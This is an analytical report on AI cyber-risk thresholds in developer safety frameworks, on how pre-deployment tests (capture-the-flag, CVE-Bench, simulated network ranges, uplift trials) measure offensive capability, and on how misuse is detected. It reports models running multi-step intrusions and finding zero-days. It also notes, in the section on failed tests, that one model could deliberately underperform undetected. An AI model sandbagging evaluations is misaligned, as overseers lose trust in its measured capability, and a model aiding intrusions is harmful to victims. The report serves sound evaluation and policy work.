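# Observed misuse and pre-deployment evaluations as evidence for AI cyber risk thresholds

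## Cyber thresholds in AI safety frameworks and the evidence they call for

Several AI companies have promised to add safeguards once their models can give serious help with cyberattacks, and they look for that point mostly with tests before release. The tests were reassuring in April 2025, when OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe cyber risks. Seven months later, Anthropic reported a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Whether the two reports conflict depends partly on what each company had committed to watch for, and those commitments differ considerably.

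### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when a model has them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea in 2023, counted twelve of these policies, nine of which set capability levels that call for new protections. The policies were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one, including the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers.

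Most frameworks center on a promise that if a model can do X, the developer will do Y. X is the threshold, and the finding that obliges the developer to act is the trigger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the threshold determines when protections must increase, and a matching set of required safeguards determines by how much. When a model needs full testing, Anthropic must show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold or treat it as having crossed.

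OpenAI's procedure has more steps. Staff set "indicative" scores for automated tests, run the tests, and send the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can use the results to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for deeper study, such as having human experts try to draw out dangerous behavior. The company's leadership can reject the group's advice.

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained security puzzles that the player solves by finding a hidden string of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach its "High" level, which was a planning assumption rather than a finding that any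 model had reached it.

A puzzle tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion involves an attack chain, the sequence of stages from choosing a target to taking data, and failure at a single stage may stop the attack. Testers approximate this with a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model must complete a multi-step attack. The hardest tasks in the frameworks usually involve a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the vendor when someone finds or exploits it.

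Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the tools and help otherwise available. The counterfactual is what the same attacker would have achieved without the model. A thief who uses a chatbot throughout a break-in, but would have stolen the same files just as quickly without it, gets no uplift.

### The main thresholds

OpenAI has two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by running whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation. It is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given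 only a broad goal.

OpenAI reasons that a High model increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a new kind. A High model therefore needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those additional safeguards.

This wording dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still measuring models against the Critical threshold in September, however, when its *Path to Astra* named the first model to meet it.

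Google DeepMind has a single cyber level, "cyber uplift level 1". In version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches this level if it gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. Google also sets alert thresholds below the level to warn staff before a model reaches it. Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier, for significant rather than severe harm, in some other risk areas but not in cyber.

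Meta's 2025 framework worked backwards from three catastrophic cyber outcomes. For each outcome, it described a threat scenario and named the model abilities that would make that scenario possible. Jackson and colleagues reproduce the list of outcomes. The one closest to the other companies' concerns is "automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment". The others are finding and exploiting critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them, and widespread economic damage from long-running scams.

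Meta has since reissued the policy as version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It changes the test from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. This looks like a lower threshold, and probably a more useful one, because no model uniquely enables a threat scenario once several companies have similar models.

Unlike the other frameworks, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025, set no cyber threshold. It listed cyber operations, described as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", among the capabilities that needed more investigation. Anthropic said that neither the right threshold nor the right safeguards were clear yet. It promised testing and consultation with experts, and said that defensive uses of the same skills might make stronger safeguards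 unnecessary.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, dropped the category without resolving the question, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Four more revisions followed, ending with version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect in July. Version 2.2 was in force when Anthropic reported the espionage campaign, so the company had no defined cyber threshold when it published the best-known evidence of automated attacks.

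### What a model can do and how much harm it adds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, sorts thresholds by what they measure. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that training compute is the easiest to measure but a poor guide to danger, and that risk itself is the right quantity but very hard to estimate. Most developers have settled on capability as a middle ground. The forum also sees most cyber thresholds converging on two concerns: models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves.

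The most important distinction for evidence is between capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, and outcome thresholds, which concern how much harm it adds. Both of OpenAI's levels are capability thresholds, and Meta's are outcome thresholds.

The forum classifies Google's cyber level as a capability threshold, as Google itself does, while Anterola and colleagues classify it as an outcome threshold. The outcome label fits the wording better because Google's sentence doesn't specify which task a model would have to perform.

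One good demonstration can show that a model meets a capability threshold. If a model takes over a well-defended simulated network from start to finish, it has that capability, regardless of who would use it or why. OpenAI tries to search fairly for such demonstrations by testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to divide up tasks). It still treats the result as a lower bound, because outsiders may later get more out of the same model. Passing a test is therefore much stronger evidence that a model has a capability than failing is that it lacks one. A real intrusion can also count as a demonstration if investigators can establish how much of the work the model did and how well defended the target was.

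An outcome threshold needs more. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm for each type of attack as a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that one succeeds × harm per success

The harm a model adds is the harm expected from cyberattacks with the model minus the harm expected without it. Tests help estimate mainly the chance that an attack succeeds, while incident reports help estimate how often attackers try and what victims lose. Nobody directly observes the counterfactual, which is the harm that would occur without the model. Developers can approximate it with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't, but these studies cover only their participants, not the world's criminals.

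A model can meet one kind of threshold and miss the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 intrusions of some type each year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $2 million. Expected harm is $200 million a year. A developer then releases a model that can run such an intrusion from start to finish against a reasonably hardened target, which meets the wording of OpenAI's High threshold. Attempts rise only to 1,500, because most criminals lack access to the model or already have tools that work, and the success rate and the loss per success don't change. Expected harm rises to $300 million a year. The added $100 million is less than a thousandth of the "hundreds of billions of dollars" at which OpenAI starts to call harm severe. If Google's threshold were anywhere near that level, the model would fall far short of it.

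How much harm a model adds also depends on who can access it. The same model adds less harm if only vetted customers can use it, and may add more if the developer publishes its weights, since anyone can then copy it and remove its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues account for this with a multiplier for the conditions of release, set at 1 for ordinary public access, and say that their values are illustrative guesses.

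The opposite mismatch is also possible, since a model could add a great deal of harm across many users without carrying out a complete attack on its own. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that the High threshold is vague and depends on "automating", when models might massively boost human attackers well before they automate anything. The objection is strongest against the half of the definition that lists examples. The other half, "removes existing bottlenecks", could arguably cover a model that only assists attackers, though OpenAI gives no example of one.

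One reason to accept these mismatches is that capability tests produce results before release, when outcome estimates are largely forecasts. OpenAI points out that developers may need safeguards against harms that have never happened, and records of past incidents don't help with those.

In practice, the two kinds of threshold draw on much the same tests. Google's alert thresholds may rest on evaluation results and expert judgment. In Meta's 2025 scenario for the automated compromise of a company, the enabling ability was reliable success on complex capture-the-flag challenges at the level of a professional. Such a score is evidence of skill, but estimating harm from it also requires assumptions about attackers and victims.

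### Gaps in the wording

Critics inside and outside the industry say the thresholds leave out much of what a tester would need to know. The Frontier Model Forum observes that companies set thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift without saying how much that is, so each developer must use its own judgment. Many thresholds also don't specify whose abilities the model would have to raise, or what baseline to compare against. The table shows what several of them specify, using the texts that Jackson and colleagues collected and Google's current version.

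| Threshold | Attacker specified | Comparison specified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | None | None |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | None | No generative AI |
| Meta, automated compromise (2025) | None | Price of black-market services, or time taken |
| Anthropic, cyber operations (2025) | None | None |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | None |
| Amazon, critical | Moderate skill, such as undergraduate-level knowledge | Other public research or tools |
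| Magic, critical (zero-day discovery) | Malicious expert | Cost falls at least tenfold |

OpenAI and Google could have been more specific in their cyber thresholds, as they were for biological weapons. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons specifies both an attacker, the "novice" with basic training, and a baseline for comparison, the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's general criteria for choosing which risks to track, including cyber, also mention the 2021 date, but its cyber threshold does not. Google's threshold for biological and similar weapons specifies "low to medium resourced actors", while its cyber threshold doesn't specify an attacker.

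An attacker's skill matters because a model that helps a beginner a great deal can be of almost no use to an intelligence service. Most frameworks focus on beginners, and the forum notes that they generally leave out the most skilled and best-funded groups, which may gain less from a model but can do the most damage. The forum also leaves open how to count uplift that is small for each person but large in total, as when thousands of novices each become slightly more effective.

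The choice of baseline can determine the result. Comparing a model with a world without generative AI counts everything that AI assistance adds. If the comparison is with models already on the market, each new model may add almost nothing, even as their combined effect grows. Google uses the first, stricter baseline to define its threshold. When it later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, however, it may take into account that other companies' public models are just as capable and less well guarded. OpenAI reserves a similar right to adjust its safeguards in response to another developer, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than that developer.

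The thresholds also depend on how well the target is defended, which they describe as "reasonably hardened", "hardened" or "best-practice-protected". The forum finds little agreement on what counts as best practice, so two testers could build quite different networks, run the same model against both, and reach opposite conclusions about whether it meets the same threshold.

There is also no common scale for severity. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The California law, as Anterola and colleagues summarize it, sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that caused $100 billion in damage could therefore be far above the legal threshold but below OpenAI's.

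Jackson and colleagues attribute many of these problems to industry thresholds that typically lack grounding in specific threat models and have weak ties to empirical evidence. They want quantitative thresholds with stated uncertainty, so that developers can tell when they are approaching one. Anterola and colleagues worry more about who does the checking. Companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. When one company's wording is looser or harder to check, its competitors face pressure to loosen theirs.

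## How pre-deployment tests measure offensive cyber capability

A pre-deployment evaluation estimates what a model could do in a real attack from its performance on artificial ones. Testers choose which attacks matter, find tasks that resemble them, give the model tools and a budget, and score the runs. Each of these choices can change the result. In November 2025, one OpenAI model scored almost three times as high as GPT-5 on the company's own security puzzles, but an outside firm found it no better than GPT-5 at attacking computers.

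### From a threat to a score

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) shows how one developer derived tests from a threat. OpenAI reviewed past incidents that had caused severe harm in the ways its High threshold describes. Each had required the ability to find advanced exploits (ways of turning a software flaw into an attack), run an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden. The company then chose a test for each skill: capture-the-flag challenges, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, and a cyber range.

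The model usually works through a scaffold on a Linux computer with common attack tools already installed. Testers limit how long it can try. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark, allows 150 steps for breaking into a web application and 500 for attacks that continue across an internal network, with two hours for each task. Other testers limit tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its standard puzzles and 100 million on its ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the model was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens could presumably get further.

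The scoring rule matters as much as the budget. OpenAI runs each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times and reports "pass@12", the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. For known vulnerabilities it reports "pass@1", the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@12 = 1 − (1 − p)^12

A model that solves a puzzle one time in ten has a pass@12 of 72 percent, meaning a 72 percent chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts. This score is reasonable for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, since one success is enough. It overstates the model's usefulness to an attacker if failed attempts set off alarms, which is partly why OpenAI uses a stricter measure to test consistency.

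### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

Capture-the-flag challenges are the oldest and cheapest of these tests. OpenAI's set for GPT-5 had more than 100 public challenges, which an in-house expert sorted into high school, college and professional levels. Challenges in the upper two levels required at least two linked steps that a model couldn't copy from a textbook. AISI sorts its challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them, from technical people with little security background to experts with ten or more years of experience.

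A model that finds the flag in a capture-the-flag challenge has clearly solved the puzzle. But someone designed the puzzle to have a solution, and it contains little of what surrounds a real intrusion. OpenAI notes that it leaves out, among other things, deceiving people, adapting to an opponent, and running a campaign across messy real-world data and systems.

Benchmarks of known vulnerabilities use flaws from real software. One of them, CVE-Bench, tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges and made them harder by withholding the description of the flaw and the application's source code. The benchmark leaves out operating systems, where flaws are often more useful to attackers. The flaws it uses are also public, so a model may have read about them during training.

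A cyber range tests whether a model can combine its skills. Anterola and colleagues treat the chance of completing an attack chain as the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success in the earlier ones. A model would complete a 32-stage chain about 3 percent of the time if it had a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, 19 percent of the time at 95 percent, and 52 percent of the time at 98 percent. A modest gain in reliability at each stage can therefore turn near-certain failure on a range into frequent success, while scores on single puzzles hardly change.

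The security firm Irregular tests models for several developers. Its *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that testing only single tasks underestimates operational risk. But if such tests miss these failures, they should overestimate the risk.

Ranges are easier than real networks in other ways. OpenAI's range had no defenders or monitoring that could have interrupted the model. It also had less of the clutter that builds up on a network people use, so the best route of attack was easier to find.

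### OpenAI's verdicts in 2025

According to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks in early 2024. Models did better in August 2025, but OpenAI concluded that its GPT-5 models still fell below the High threshold. The main reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, did about as well as the older o3 on capture-the-flag challenges and solved none of the five cyber range scenarios without help. With hints, it occasionally solved two of the easier scenarios.

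A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did better, solving one of the easier scenarios in 2 of 30 attempts without hints. OpenAI said this was probably because the larger model typically stopped sooner. If so, the cyber range test partly measured persistence, which a scaffold can supply.

Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, gave gpt-5-thinking 50 turns on each of the firm's own challenges. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium and none of the 4 hard. The firm judged that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

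Others soon got better results from GPT-5. XBOW sells automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a customer's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. Its scaffold gives the model specialized tools and divides the work among several agents directed by a coordinator. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reported that switching to GPT-5 raised the system's pass rate on an internal benchmark from 55 to 79 percent. In a timed run against live targets, the system broke into nearly twice as many as before.

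XBOW has an interest in showing that platforms like its own matter. Its figures also compare GPT-5 with other models inside the same scaffold, so they don't show how much the scaffold added. They do suggest that GPT-5 was much better than earlier models at this kind of work, an improvement that OpenAI's tests had not shown. The results probably differ because of elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. OpenAI had warned that better scaffolds could raise its scores substantially.

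By November, scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27 to 76 percent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also passed four older range scenarios that GPT-5 had failed, and two of four new ones. OpenAI attributed much of the improvement to compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. The company let the model use up to ten windows.

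Irregular tested the same model without making full use of compaction and found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. The two testers used different tasks, so compaction may not fully explain why their results differ. Even so, neither score is an adequate measure of the model's capability without a description of the test set-up.

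OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against classifying the model as High. The company said that the CVE-Bench result was strong but fell short of the consistency that large-scale operations require. VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI coding grows teeth* reports that OpenAI's next Codex model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 87 percent on CVE-Bench, slightly higher than its predecessor, but 72.7 percent on the cyber range, down from 81.8. The range scores correspond to 8 and 9 passes out of 11, so the apparent decline could be due to a single scenario.

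### The British institute's 32-step range

AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines across four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and must reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

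AISI counts completed steps as well as finished attacks, so unsuccessful runs also provide some information. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10.

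In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave new completion rates of 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

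The table shows how many times each model completed The Last Ones, with exact 95 percent confidence intervals for its long-run success rate.

| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

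AISI has also used the range to estimate how soon similar abilities reach models that anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. AISI regards this as weaker evidence than the results from its larger set of puzzles. When a model stalls partway through a range, the number of steps it completed doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next one or lost track of a long plan.

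Like OpenAI's range, AISI's has no active defenders or defensive software, and it does not penalize a model for actions that would trigger an alert. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended corporate systems once someone has given it network access. The institute plans harder ranges with monitoring and staff who respond to attacks as they happen.

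### How little ten runs can rule out

The intervals in the table are wide because ten runs are very few. When a model fails every run, the upper end of the interval is the success rate p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.025

where n is the number of runs. For ten runs, p is about 31 percent. A model that completed the attack 31 percent of the time would still fail ten times in a row about once in 40 such tests. A model that succeeded one time in ten would do so 35 percent of the time.

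A success rate of one in ten could matter a great deal to an attacker, since it would mean about 100 successful intrusions against 1,000 networks as weak as the simulated one. Testers would need 72 consecutive failures to lower the upper limit on the success rate to 5 percent, and 368 to lower it to 1 percent. According to AISI, a full run costs about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the model fees would be roughly $6,000 for 72 runs and $31,000 for 368. Even with staff time and computers added, that seems affordable for a developer deciding whether to release a leading model.

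OpenAI's ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at one cyber range scenario in July 2025. When OpenAI ran the scenario 30 times for the GPT-5 release, the same system solved it once, and the company attributed the difference to the larger number of trials. The original result was compatible with a true success rate as high as 21 percent.

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. GPT-5.5's move from two completions to three is almost no evidence of a difference in capability. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six is also weak evidence, because two equally capable models that each succeed a little under half the time would differ by at least three completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed, is better evidence that it had improved.

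More runs would reduce only the uncertainty from chance variation when a model attacks the same network repeatedly, which is all the intervals describe. AISI had only two ranges in May, and a third might be much harder or much easier for every model in the table.

### Tests on real software

Puzzles and benchmarks contain flaws that someone already knows about, so they can't fully test whether a model can find a zero-day. To test that, Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gives a model an objective on current software or hardware products, with no planted flaw or prepared route. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's solutions used zero-days in widely deployed products. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top tier, and Irregular saw no successful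 attack on a fully hardened target.

Irregular groups the challenges by how hard it expects them to be, but the models' success rates don't follow that order well. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. Human expectations of difficulty are apparently a poor guide to how these models perform, so it is risky to assume that a model that fails at one level will also fail at the next.

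In its other suites, Irregular found that Astra's average success on long, multi-stage operations was 59 percent, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52 percent on evasion, the ability to avoid detection, compared with 51 percent for Sol. This lack of progress on evasion is easy to miss on ranges with no defenders, where a model has nothing to evade.

OpenAI also had experts direct the model at difficult targets and examine its output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to build a working attack within 12 hours. OpenAI reported that in a similar test on a hardened browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

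These successes seem to conflict with Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets. The two testers may have defined "hardened" differently, chosen different products, or given the model different amounts of time and guidance. Outsiders can't easily tell, because OpenAI withheld the product names and configurations to protect systems that might remain unpatched. That precaution is sensible, but it prevents others from checking the result by repeating the test. OpenAI also can't repeat the test on its next model under the same conditions once the vendors have fixed the flaws. Expert-led assessment is the most realistic of these tests, but its results are the hardest to compare over time, and a few successes don't give a success rate.

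### Trials with human participants

These tests all measure what a model can do, but many thresholds concern how much a model helps a person, which only uplift studies test directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run at the research organization RAND for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI.

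Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among more technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Much of the novices' gain came in the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping people get started, either by teaching basic skills or by keeping them motivated.

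The 18-point gain was not statistically significant, but it would be considerable if it were real, and the trial may have been too small to confirm it. Participants with AI access also used models with their safeguards on, and half met refusals, so the trial measured uplift from the products as ordinary customers used them. OpenAI's capability tests try to measure what a model could do with refusals removed, which is closer to the position of an attacker who has got around them.

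The bigger problem was that the trial was already out of date when it appeared in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total model fees. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people did little beyond dealing with frozen processes.

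The rerun had no control group, so it isn't strictly an uplift study. But most of the original participants couldn't finish the harder challenges in eight hours with a chatbot, so an agent must give novices a very large advantage on these tasks. The targets were still passive and vulnerable. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders, partly because AI may also be making real defenders better.

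The evidence is also mixed on whether experts or novices gain more from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes data that the training company Hack The Box collected in a three-day competition among 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without them, while less-skilled teams did worse with agents. This is the reverse of RAND's tentative finding that novices gained more. The competition wasn't a randomized trial, so the teams with agents may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores.

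### Saturation and contamination

Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. The Decoder reports that every leading model has solved all of AISI's basic puzzles since at least February 2026. On AISI's expert puzzles, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch. Mythos Preview had scored 73 percent in AISI's April report, so the order of the two models is weak evidence of which is more capable.

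Saturation also affects AISI's estimates of how fast models are improving. The institute measures tasks by how long a human expert would take, and estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026, AISI calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin, but AISI has too few long tasks to measure by how much. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

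AISI could estimate this trend only by keeping its limit of 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit success rates are too high for the calculation to work. The limit also keeps results comparable from year to year, but it makes them understate what the newest models can do. The trend line is therefore useful for judging the pace of progress, but it isn't an upper bound on what an attacker could get from the same model.

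Contamination is a separate problem that occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their solutions. OpenAI faced both problems when Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. The perfect score left no room to measure further improvement, and Astra might have memorized some of the solutions. OpenAI responded by building a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Researchers had disclosed these flaws more recently, so they were less likely to be in Astra's training data.

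Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an online commentary. Contamination could explain the drop from 100 percent, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. OpenAI also found that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, so memory can't account for all of its skill. While working on the known flaws, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack, which is a harder skill than the benchmark was designed to measure.

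Rebuilding a test fixes contamination only for a while, because later models may train on material about the new flaws. Rebuilding also means new scores can't be compared directly with older ones. OpenAI changed its capture-the-flag set in July 2025 and expanded its cyber range in both August and November, so its published results don't form a continuous series.

### What a pass and a failure each establish

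A pass shows that a model completed a particular task at least once, with a particular scaffold and budget. If the task was new to the model, the pass is strong evidence of the skill involved. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed, or whether it would get past defenders that the test didn't include. If the testers gave the model access to the network in a cyber range, a pass also doesn't show that the model could have broken in itself.

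How much a failed test shows about a model's capability depends on why the model failed. When Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower in April, AISI noted that it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed the range the following month. A failure is stronger evidence of inability when the model made little progress despite many runs, a generous budget and a strong scaffold. Testers also need some assurance that the model was trying, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when pushed to do so.

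In 2025 OpenAI's decision rule gave too much weight to failed tests. OpenAI called excelling on the puzzles, CVE-Bench and the cyber range "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, so falling short on any one of them kept a model below the threshold. In February 2026 OpenAI instead applied the safeguards for a High rating to GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it couldn't rule that out.

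## How AI misuse is detected, investigated and reported

Most evidence of how attackers use AI models comes from model providers and incident responders. Providers may notice suspicious use in their own records. Incident responders, specialists who examine computers after a break-in, may find traces of AI on a victim's or an attacker's machines. Each sees a different part of the same crime, so the published numbers depend a good deal on who investigated.

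### What a model provider sees

A provider has records of the attacker's requests and the model's replies. When the model works as an agent, it runs commands and reads the results, so the provider's records can also cover much of what happened on the victim's network.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic turns records of misuse into statistics. Automated safeguards flag some accounts, and the company's threat intelligence team finds others. The team summarizes what each account did and matches it against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Each account then gets a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact.

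Anthropic adds the points so that an attacker who has built working malware still scores high when nobody has found a victim. A calculation of expected harm would multiply the points instead. The score ranks cases by how much attention they deserve, and Guru and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

Guru and colleagues applied the method to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to classify. In 69 percent of them, the attacker used the model to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5 percent used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are doing riskier things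 with AI, but accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Leads also come from outside the company. Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes an investigation into North Koreans who used Claude to hold remote jobs under false pretenses. Anthropic found many of their accounts through public reporting, then more by exchanging information privately with partners.

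The main limit on detection is that a provider can see only what happens on its own service. Anthropic can't see what an attacker does with a competitor's model, and no provider can see a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware. Theft of customers' credentials makes detection even harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used only stolen access keys for a month, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

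### What an incident responder finds

Incident responders start from the damage and can often establish how the attacker got in, which machines the attacker reached, and what data left the network by examining the affected computers. They can also find AI use that no provider would have noticed. For example, ITPro's summary of a September 2026 Google report describes a China-linked group that attacked American medical facilities and hosted its own model on cloud systems it had broken into.

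AI use is harder to recognize from the outside than stolen data, because a person could have written the same code or sent the same email. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity concluded with high confidence that a group it tracks was using language models. The Stack reports that Volexity warned that no single piece of evidence can settle the question. Volexity based its conclusion on the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace, and the variety of its campaigns, taken together.

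Sometimes the traces are more direct. CyberInsider describes an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026, covered in the same Google report, in which the attacker had written instructions that let AI agents search for weaknesses and deal with errors without constant supervision. Google's researchers considered the techniques familiar but the operation's speed and independence important. But unless the attacker leaves the conversation logs behind, a responder can't tell how often the model refused a request or a person had to correct it.

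Google runs the Gemini models and also owns Mandiant, an incident response business. The May edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series from Google's threat intelligence group, drew on Mandiant's investigations, Gemini, and the group's own research. In principle, this lets Google compare what an attacker asked for with what the attacker achieved, at least when the attacker used Gemini against a Mandiant client.

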